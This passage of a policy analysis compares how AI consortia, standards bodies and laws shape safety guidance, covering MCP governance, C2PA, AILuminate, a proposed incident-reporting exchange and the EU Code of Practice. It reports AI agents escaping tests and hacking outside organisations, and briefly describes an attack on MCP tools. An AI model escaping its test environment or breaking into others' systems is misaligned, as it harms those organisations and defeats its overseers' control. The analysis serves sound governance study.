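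Under the current plan, Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they could later if their models cross a capability threshold set by the authority. Leaving them out protects them from rules their rivals wrote, but it also leaves their models untested, which is a serious gap for any hazard where the risk depends on the least careful firm. Applying a threshold to every developer would improve both coverage and protection from rivals' rules, if someone other than the three founders helped set it.

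Austin mainly objects that the public has no voice. Austin cites one poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and another in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation. These polls don't show whom the public would choose to write the standards, but a body that the developers fund and run hardly seems independent.

Companies can argue that some safety information is too dangerous to share widely, and the Forum's closed arrangements make sense for information such as instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. But some of a small group's decisions involve no secrets, such as how many days a developer has to report an incident or what qualifications an auditor needs, and outsiders could take part in those.

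The evidence on whether small groups are faster is mixed. The three companies went from Hassabis's proposal to choosing possible leaders for a new body in about ten weeks, but the Forum's members needed far longer to agree on sharing information. The much broader Dumfries group finished its principles in under three months, and the Partnership planned to take about six months to produce a detailed draft. A group's speed seems to depend at least as much on what it is trying to agree on as on its size.

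Finally, defenders can say that a small group needn't stay small. The Forum admitted two more companies within about a year, and the authority's membership is still undecided. The Accord is a less encouraging example of how a group can widen. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed new federal rules, signed a voluntary text that let each company define most of its own duties. They might accept a stricter standard later, but in response to pressure from customers or legislators rather than an invitation from their rivals.

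## The record of AI consortia that write technical specifications and tests

The Agentic AI Foundation has about fifty times as many members as the Frontier Model Forum, yet it maintains specifications exact enough for a computer to follow. This seems to seriously weaken the claim that a large membership makes guidance vague, though how much depends on who writes the specifications and what happens to a firm that ignores them.

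### The Agentic AI Foundation

An AI agent that schedules meetings needs access to calendars, email and perhaps a customer database. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool, so ten applications and fifty tools needed 500 connectors. If all sixty follow one format, each needs one piece of connecting software, or sixty in total. Anthropic launched such a format, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

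The Agentic AI Foundation came a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block each gave it a project they had already built, as InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported. OpenAI's project, AGENTS.md, is a convention for giving instructions to coding agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had already adopted it, according to the foundation's launch announcement.

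The Agentic AI Foundation's membership grew from 170 organisations in April 2026 to 247 in August, the figure in Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). By 22 October it had reached 305, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The newest members include the Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation, Mozilla, several universities and NIST, so the membership is varied as well as large. Members' decision-making powers depend on their tier, as the foundation's price list shows.

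| Tier | Dues for organisations already in the Linux Foundation | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared board seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people to committees |
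| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote, but may propose working groups |

The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, so a non-profit can get a route to the board by paying for Gold membership. NIST and the universities are Associates.

#### Who controls the wording

The board appointed a technical committee, which approved the rules for admitting new projects but, like the board, doesn't write the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation lists eight committee members, one from each of the eight Platinum companies, with Anthropic's employee as chair.

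The Model Context Protocol's governance rules give two lead maintainers the final say and a veto over any decision. They appoint and remove the other core maintainers, currently six. The group meets every two weeks to vote on proposals, which anyone may submit. Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, which then needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company.

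Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, and no seat is reserved for a company. Employers may still have some influence, since the maintainers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. But paying $350,000 doesn't get a company a vote on the specification, and the 305 members don't have to agree on its wording.

The number of outside contributors is far larger. The Agentic AI Foundation counts 17,327 of them, and 3,688 contributing organisations. They can find mistakes and suggest improvements but cannot block anything, so the maintainers get much of the benefit of a large group with little delay.

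The maintainers introduced this arrangement in July 2025, before the foundation existed, according to a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A lead maintainer later wrote that it had held up well through two releases and the move to the foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). He is not a neutral judge of the project, but both releases did come out.

The protocol shows that a large, varied group can support exact wording that a handful of people control, but it is weak evidence that such a group can agree on that wording itself. Anthropic had also settled the basic design before its rivals joined, which removed the kind of contest between sponsors that slowed Simcoe's internet committees.

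#### Adoption, and a warning that developers missed

Adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been fast. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that programmers downloaded the protocol's TypeScript toolkit, one of several, about 296 million times in October 2026, up from 35 million the previous November. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls through the protocol as in January.

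Download counts can exceed the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same toolkit every time they rebuild a program, and other popular toolkits download it automatically. ChatGPT's figure rose partly because OpenAI was expanding its support for connected tools. Still, these numbers reflect what people did, and most AI guidance has no evidence of that kind.

The foundation's share of the credit is harder to judge. OpenAI had adopted the protocol before the foundation existed, and the toolkit already had 35 million monthly downloads. Neutral ownership may have reassured companies that didn't want to depend on Anthropic, but the use of agents was growing quickly anyway. David Soria Parra, the protocol's co-creator, said at a conference in April 2026 that people adopted it because writing the same connectors over and over was miserable.

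The maintainers can also change the protocol without losing its users. In July 2026 they released a version in which every request carries all the information needed to answer it, so a busy service can send each request to any of its servers. Cloud companies and toolkit makers announced support within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*.

Developers have been much slower to follow some of the protocol's security advice. At the April conference, the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh demonstrated an attack in which a malicious website uses a visitor's browser to send commands to a tool running on the visitor's computer. In Chrome, the attack takes about three seconds. It worked on products from Google, Docker and Amazon, and on the protocol's official inspection tool. The specification already contained a warning about the attack. But many toolkits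 did not include the fix by default, and most developers didn't know about the problem, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026).

Leitschuh chose his targets, so the demonstration doesn't show what share of products were vulnerable. It does show that some developers implemented the specification's message format but left out its security check. A developer who gets the format wrong finds out immediately because the tool won't connect, whereas a tool without the security check works normally until someone attacks it. The same maintainers wrote both parts for the same users, so the difference in adoption can't be due to membership.

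### Signed records of where an image came from

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a specification that is just as exact, but its success depends on companies that gain much less from following it. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI later joined its steering committee. The specification defines a record that the public sees under the name Content Credentials.

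1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator lists facts about the file, such as which device or model made it, and when.
2. The software computes a hash of the image, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It signs the list and the hash with a secret key. A certificate states who holds that key.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file. If someone later edits the image with compatible software, that program adds a new record that refers to the old one.
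5. Software at the other end recomputes the hash and checks the signature and the certificate. If the image or the record has changed since signing, the check fails.

A valid record shows who vouched for the information in it and that nobody has altered the file since, but the information may still be false if the signer was careless. A missing record shows nothing, since anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot.

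The format does very well on the four questions for specificity because a computer can check whether a record is valid. But each social network decides whether to keep the record and display it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its record, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same year, the news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts across several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

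These tests are more than a year old, and the platforms may have changed since. But at the time, companies that had formally joined C2PA were failing to deliver its main benefit to the people it was meant for. A membership list or a count of compatible cameras would have suggested much more success.

One difficulty is that a record has to stay intact through every step between the maker and the viewer. Suppose an image generator, an editing program, a platform and a viewing app each handle records properly 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, a viewer will see the record only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Broad adoption therefore matters more for these records than for a protocol that connects two programs, where two companies can benefit even if nobody else takes part.

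The companies' incentives differ too. Platforms commonly compress uploads, which can strip out the record unless an engineer preserves it. A label also takes up screen space, which platforms guard closely, according to a participant in Partnership on AI's synthetic media work. Viewers benefit when a platform keeps the record and displays the label, but the platform has to do the work and give up the space, and it loses little if it does neither. C2PA succeeded in writing a compatibility standard for the file, but displaying the label is closer to a safety obligation.

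### Grades for chatbots

MLCommons, a consortium best known for tests of how fast computers run AI, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The working group that developed it included people from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, academics from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven, and representatives of civil society.

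They agreed on twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. The first version had 24,000 prompts, half of which MLCommons kept secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's written rules.

Most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference system built from small, openly available models. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference system gives a harmful response to 2% of prompts.

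| Grade | Rule | Harmful responses in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% harmful responses | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | More than 6% |

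Companies, academics and civil-society groups agreed on a definition of a harmful answer that was precise enough for a machine to apply, though the question can be as contentious as the definition of "tracking" was. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument that varied members produce vague texts.

The stakes were lower, though, because AILuminate requires nothing of a developer with a "Poor" grade. The members therefore never had to agree on how safe a chatbot must be before its release. A company has less reason to object to a measurement than to a requirement, but some conflict remains because a bad grade is embarrassing, and MLCommons published the first grades itself instead of leaving this to the developers.

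The grades change conduct only if somebody acts on them. A hospital could refuse to buy any chatbot graded below "Very Good", or a developer could delay a release until the model reached that grade. Either would be better evidence of practical effect than a list of models that have taken the test. Most of the grades are also relative, so a "Good" model may be about as harmful as an ordinary small one. The first version tested replies to single prompts, which is little evidence of whether an agent will break into another company's computers.

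### The Open Secure AI Alliance and its SAFE proposal

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test, broken into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and taken data. Six days later, Nvidia and more than twenty partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared security tools. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance grew to more than 120 members within about a week and published draft guidelines for reporting such incidents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

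The draft proposes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports from members, look for recurring failures and recommend controls. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would have to report. These include an AI system entering someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. The table applies the four questions to the main duties, using details from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

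| Proposed duty | Who must act? | What must they do? | When, or at what threshold? | What evidence would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Members | Send SAFE a confidential first report | Within four business days of a listed event, or of certain near misses | The report, with saved prompts, tool calls and permissions |
| Warn customers | Members | Notify customers of a data exposure | Within 72 hours if the exposure is "credible" | The notice |
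| Inform the public | Members | Publish a preliminary factual report | Within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints" | The published report |
| Follow up | Members | Provide an update on repairs | Within 90 days | The update |

Partnership on AI's guidance told developers to report "critical" incidents to "appropriate" regulators and partners, but set no deadline. The SAFE draft, from an organisation with a similar number of members, is far more specific about incident reporting. It also says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a developer could not withhold a report on the grounds that its agent had believed the target was a simulation.

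The duty to publish is the weakest, because almost any company's lawyers could find a legal or investigative constraint on publishing an embarrassing report. Outsiders might therefore learn very little, but SAFE could still find patterns in the confidential reports.

This comparison isn't a fair test of breadth, even though the two groups have a similar number of members. The alliance's members are mostly businesses, with few of the campaign groups that belong to Partnership on AI. Its drafters also had the advantage of writing three years later, on a narrower subject, with real incidents to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, published in November 2025, noted that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of that July. SAFE's drafters avoided this problem by listing particular events instead of defining the term.

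More importantly, the 120 members haven't agreed to these duties. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the text as a request for comments, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments after the alliance moved to the foundation in September. Five companies can write an exact draft within days, so whether the deadlines remain in the text after the comments will be a better test of what a large group can accept.

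#### The developers outside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the draft proposal came out, although the incidents that made it look urgent were caused by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If they stay out, the proposal will cover few of the companies whose conduct worries people most, however many banks and security vendors sign up.

The three companies do take part in other security work. In June 2026 they joined Akrites, a group of about twenty organisations that finds and fixes flaws in widely used open-source software, according to Linux Foundation (2026). Nvidia is also a member. Fixing shared software helps everyone who uses it, whereas under SAFE a developer would be asked to disclose its own failures. The alliance also campaigns for open models, which may make it a poor fit for companies that sell mostly closed ones.

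Nvidia's leading role was another possible obstacle. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, which should make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to contribute. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes SAFE's intended membership as extending well beyond software vendors to include customers, independent researchers, and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

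Even under neutral management, a company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and lost customers, and Axios noted that SAFE offers no formal legal protection. SAFE is modelled on a NASA programme in which aviation workers confidentially report safety problems. US regulators generally waive the penalty when someone promptly reports an unintentional violation to that programme, but SAFE has no similar inducement. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" so far, but companies had not yet had to report anything.

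### What a costly safety rule can borrow

The Model Context Protocol was helped by having a small group control the text, a company contribute a design that already worked, and users who benefited from following the same standard as everyone else. Of these, a consortium could copy small-group control for almost any subject. It could let a few maintainers write a rule on testing or incident reports, take suggestions from hundreds of members, and explain its decisions in public.

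A company that dislikes the protocol's maintainers can copy the specification and develop its own version, but it would then lose its connections to everyone else's tools. A developer that writes itself an easier testing rule loses no such connections, so the maintainers of a safety rule could write it precisely but would have much less power to keep anyone following it.

The practice of starting from a working design also transfers fairly well to tests and report forms. A drafting group that starts with one people have already used can work on its known faults instead of arguing about what to build. The risk is that the design will suit the company that brought it. Rivals could accept Anthropic's protocol because it was free to use and took little work to adopt. But a safety test that one developer had built around its own models might give that developer better scores, and its competitors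 would have good reason to resist it.

The gain from matching is the hardest feature to reproduce, but it is sometimes possible. One way is to put the precaution into a component that everyone already uses. After Leitschuh's research, the maintainers of the protocol's TypeScript toolkit patched it against his attack. A programmer who installs a toolkit with the protection switched on gets it with almost no effort, without reading the specification, and has to do extra work to remove it.

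Large customers can create similar pressure. Amazon's internal registry of agent tools already scans for dangerous combinations, such as access to private data combined with a way to send it outside the company. Uber scrutinizes outside tools much more closely than its own. If enough customers refused to connect agents that didn't log their activity in a common format, the developers of those agents would lose sales, much as they would for using the wrong protocol. SAFE would then regularly get comparable evidence when something went wrong.

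Neither method can do much to make a developer follow a rule that requires postponing a profitable model. A delay cannot be built into a shared component, and many customers would rather have the model sooner.

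## The record of AI guidance that law refers to

A legislature can make a developer follow guidance even if doing so costs the developer money and none of its customers care. It can state a duty and leave others to work out the technical detail of how a company meets it, or let a company defend itself by showing that it followed existing guidance. The European Union and several American states have done this for AI, using guidance that hundreds of organisations helped to shape.

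### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, have extra duties. The Act states these briefly. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies how many days that means.

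The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, convened the drafting group in September 2024. The group was larger than any AI consortium described so far, but it was not a consortium, since it had no members or bylaws and dissolved when the work was done. In its closing message, which the picture agency association CEPIC posted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to three drafts. The stakeholders included model developers, companies that build on the models, trade associations, copyright holders, campaigners and academics.

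The European Commission gave participants two weeks after each meeting to comment in writing, but none of them drafted the general-purpose AI code of practice. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, 13 experts wrote the text. Farrell and Simcoe's neutral participant only chooses between other people's proposals, whereas these experts also wrote the proposals.

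The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, the second five weeks later, and the third in March 2025. The AI Office published the final version on 10 July, two months late. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to substantive disagreements between stakeholders. Even so, a group of more than a thousand finished the text within about ten months.

#### What changed between drafts

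The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final Code has a compulsory list of four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether their models threaten fundamental rights, but they no longer have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in every case.

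Campaigners considered this a serious loss. It fits the argument that a varied group drops whatever its members can't agree on. But the drafters may also have thought that discrimination was harder to tie to a model's capabilities, since it depends heavily on how a bank or an employer uses the model. The published drafts don't show which reason mattered more.

Both sides complained about the process. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* objected that model developers made up only about 4% of the stakeholders, although the Code was addressed to them. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access, which they used to argue for a weaker text.

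These complaints can both be true. Developers were a tiny minority of the participants, but they had far more influence than their numbers suggest because they also had their own workshops, which other participants did not routinely attend. The first draft drew on one of these workshops as well as on the public consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

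#### The deadline for reporting incidents

Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance also covers incident reports, so the table compares the two texts on that subject, using the four questions about specificity.

| Question | Partnership on AI's baseline practice | The Code's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The developer | A signatory whose model poses systemic risk |
| What must they do? | Notify "appropriate" regulators and partners | Send the AI Office, and national authorities where relevant, a report with listed contents |
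| When, or at what threshold? | "Critical" incidents, with no deadline | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |
| What evidence would show it? | None beyond the notice | The first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution |

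The Code answers all four questions, but it has two weaknesses. It allows an exception for "exceptional circumstances", and its deadline starts running only when the company learns that its model was involved, which gives the company an incentive not to investigate closely. Still, an auditor with access to the company's emails could find a breach.

This is the best evidence so far that a large and varied group can produce a specific text on a safety duty that companies may find costly. The group did so by giving up control of the wording, much as contributors to the Model Context Protocol do. The case doesn't show that 1,400 stakeholders could have agreed on five days if each had been able to object.

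Other parts of the Code specify the procedure precisely but leave the substance to the company. A developer must define measurable tiers of risk and explain which it considers acceptable, but it chooses the tiers itself. Two companies could therefore both follow this measure and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

#### What a signature is worth

The first companies to sign the Code, by August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

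Signing the GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are binding. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* promises signatories simpler compliance, because the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta, which did not sign, therefore has the same legal duties as signatories but must find its own way to show that it meets them. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright, because it opted out of those chapters.

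During the first year, the AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment, according to Bristows' *EU AI Act general-purpose AI Code of Practice compliance tools published*.

A club's rules normally apply only to its members, but the Act extends the Code's influence to firms that haven't signed it, because a regulator can ask them why their own methods are as good. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, saw this happen and reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected developers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

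Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company changed its conduct, because some of the Code describes what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already did. Companies that had the least to change may have found it easiest to sign.

#### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

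The first hard case involved AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. Both companies had signed the Code. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

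*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by early December and could open them that month or in January. Nobody has paid a fine under these rules, and a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

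Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, a five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack won't help with attacks that start in a test, however clearly the experts wrote it.

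The Code evidently didn't prevent these break-ins, but it may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The requests show that officials now ask developers questions that a voluntary group can't compel its members to answer, though the answers still come from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

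### Labels that the law requires

Partnership on AI's framework and the C2PA specification both let companies decide whether to label AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required many of them to do so. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, deployers must label deepfakes, and generated content must carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As with Global Privacy Control, the law determines whether companies must act, and a separate text covers how.

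The separate text is a second code of practice, on the transparency of AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the time enforcement began, compared with 18 that had submitted case reports under Partnership on AI's framework by 2025. Signing a code is much less work than writing a case report, so the gap exaggerates the difference in commitment. But companies that face a legal duty also want a recognised way to show they have met it.

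There is no good evidence yet on whether viewers see more labels. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the labelling requirements (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026), so most products have had to comply for only a few days.

C2PA's weak point is that platforms can strip out or ignore the record of where an image came from. California addressed this in a law enacted in October 2025, which gives large platforms until January 2027 to detect such records and show them to users, and forbids them to remove the records knowingly. It applies to records that follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The law doesn't name C2PA, but its drafters probably had it in mind.

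This is a direct way for a consortium's text to gain legal force. It also makes the blurred boundary between consortia and formal standards bodies matter in practice, because a platform could try to avoid the duty by arguing that a coalition of companies is not an "established standards-setting body".

### The European standards committee

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. For these, the EU relies on formal standards instead of a code. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission formally asked for standards in 2023. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, which is a stronger benefit than the Code offers.

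The European Commission described standardisation as private, "market driven and consensus-based" in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends observers and can reject the resulting standards, but it can't write their technical content.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members of the committee. It classed 55% as representing companies or consultancies, 16% as academic and 9% as civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Some consultants would dispute being counted with companies, but outsiders can't easily do a better count. When the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials replied that they held no documents showing them.

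Fees, travel and confidentiality make it harder for civil society to take part. European trade-union and consumer federations can attend and comment, but national standards bodies hold the votes. A committee task group on inclusiveness reviews a newsletter to help outsiders follow the work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that none of its contributors could attend the related ISO/IEC committee's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person.

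#### Missed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. In November 2025, according to ETUC, the groups responsible for data quality and bias hoped to have working drafts by December. Working drafts are early versions that must still go through comments and votes. In February 2026 the Commission confirmed that the standards were still in development.

Progress was uneven. In October 2025 one working group agreed unanimously on a draft about quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. That subject concerns how a company organises itself, whereas a standard on bias has to define fair treatment, and a bank and an anti-discrimination group could easily disagree about the definition.

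That same month, CEN and CENELEC told the committee to set up small drafting groups for six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if it had passed the earlier public vote. Some of the committee's experts objected, and its chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. With these changes, the standards bodies moved partway towards the Code's method, in which a few people write the text and many others comment on it.

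In June 2026, legislators adopted amendments that postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought that the amendments were largely cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time.

The public can't see who caused the delay. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* about the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. She pointed out that the finished standards would be part of EU law and could affect fundamental rights. She was still pressing the Commission in late November, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency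 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

#### The same law with two drafting rules

| | Code of Practice | JTC 21 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 1,400 stakeholders | 143 members in one count |
| Who writes the text | 13 independent experts | Working groups of the members' own experts |
| How they decide | The experts decide after hearing comments | Consensus, followed by votes of national bodies |
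| Progress | Finished in about ten months | Still in development nearly three years after the first request |
| Did the legal duties wait for the text? | No, they applied from August 2025 | Yes, legislators postponed them |

The group with roughly ten times as many participants finished first, so numbers alone do not seem to slow drafting. The comparison supports the idea that speed depends on how many people can block a text.

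The comparison is loose, however, because the committee must write a whole family of standards for thousands of companies in many industries, while the Code addresses a few dozen developers. European standards are also slow in general. When the Commission proposed reforms in October 2026, it put the average time at six years and hoped to reduce it to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). By that measure JTC 21 is not especially late, and its procedures may explain more of the delay than its membership does.

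### The NIST framework in state law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but some states have given legal weight to existing guidance. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 after 18 months of consultation. NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. As with the EU Code, a single body decided the text after many others had commented, although here that body was a government agency and the text was voluntary.

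The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with a list of outcomes. A typical outcome reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The organisation must decide how much risk to tolerate and document the decision as evidence, but nothing limits the amount it may choose. NIST intended this because it wanted a text that a hospital, a bank and a software start-up could all use, and it stated that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance.

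Texas has made compliance with this flexible text part of a legal defence. Its AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the framework's companion document on generative AI or another recognised framework.

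This gives companies a reason to adopt the guidance, which is the first step towards practical effect. But the defence is only as strict as the guidance. A company that has documented a very high tolerance for risk has arguably done what the framework suggests, so a court could end up protecting it just for its documentation. The requirement that the company find the violation itself is more useful, because a company can't meet it without looking for violations.

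Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included a similar defence, but legislators postponed the Act before anyone could use the defence. Referring to guidance in a statute does little to get companies to adopt it if they expect the statute to change.

#### Frontier developers and "industry-consensus best practices"

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

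Suppose the Frontier Model Forum publishes a guide that recommends testing a model for hacking ability 30 days before release. Under SB 53, a developer is bound by the guide only if its own framework says it follows the guide. If that developer then tests only a week before release, it has broken its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The same limit applies if the developer falsely claims to have complied.

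If the guide had recommended "timely" testing instead, the attorney general would have little to enforce. So the statute can strengthen precise guidance but does almost nothing for vague guidance. It may also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, since each definite promise is one they could breach. A developer can describe its approach to outside standards in a few noncommittal sentences, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how many standards it must adopt.

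New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply similar duties to large developers from the start of 2027. Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors need criteria to check against, and if a developer's framework cites a consortium's test, they can check whether the developer ran it. For most of the guidance described so far, nobody outside the company can check whether the developer followed it.

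### Lobbying and delay

One objection to this is that companies fight hardest over texts that can hurt them. Simcoe found that commercial interests slowed only endorsed internet standards, which gives the objection some support, since legal force, like endorsement, increases what a member can gain or lose from the wording.

The European record partly fits this pattern. American companies lobbied over the Code, the experts finished late, and the compulsory list of risks became shorter. Companies have a further reason to keep a text undemanding when following it brings legal benefits, because an easy standard is worth more to them if meeting it guarantees compliance with the law.

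But talks with no law behind them, such as those on facial recognition and Do Not Track, have also produced late or weak texts.

Developers of general-purpose models had less to gain from delay than advertisers had in the Do Not Track talks. The Act's duties would begin in August 2025 with or without a Code, and the Commission could write common rules itself if the experts failed to finish. A developer that blocked the Code would have faced the same duties, either with less guidance on how to meet them or with rules it liked less.

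The high-risk standards had a weaker version of this protection. The Act allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" when standards are missing, and the October 2026 proposal would clarify when it may do so. In practice, though, the missing standards became an argument for postponing the law. There is no evidence that anyone on the committee stalled to delay the law, though such evidence would be hard to find because the committee's minutes are secret. Still, the late standards helped companies that wanted to put off the high-risk rules, whereas a late Code would not have helped companies put off the rules for general-purpose models.

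## Experiments and compliance scores: whether written guidance changes conduct

Most AI guidance has no legal force, so it works only if people choose to act on it. Researchers have tested this in two main ways. They have given a text to some people and not others and compared their decisions, and they have checked companies' promises against what the companies later published.

### A code of ethics put to the test

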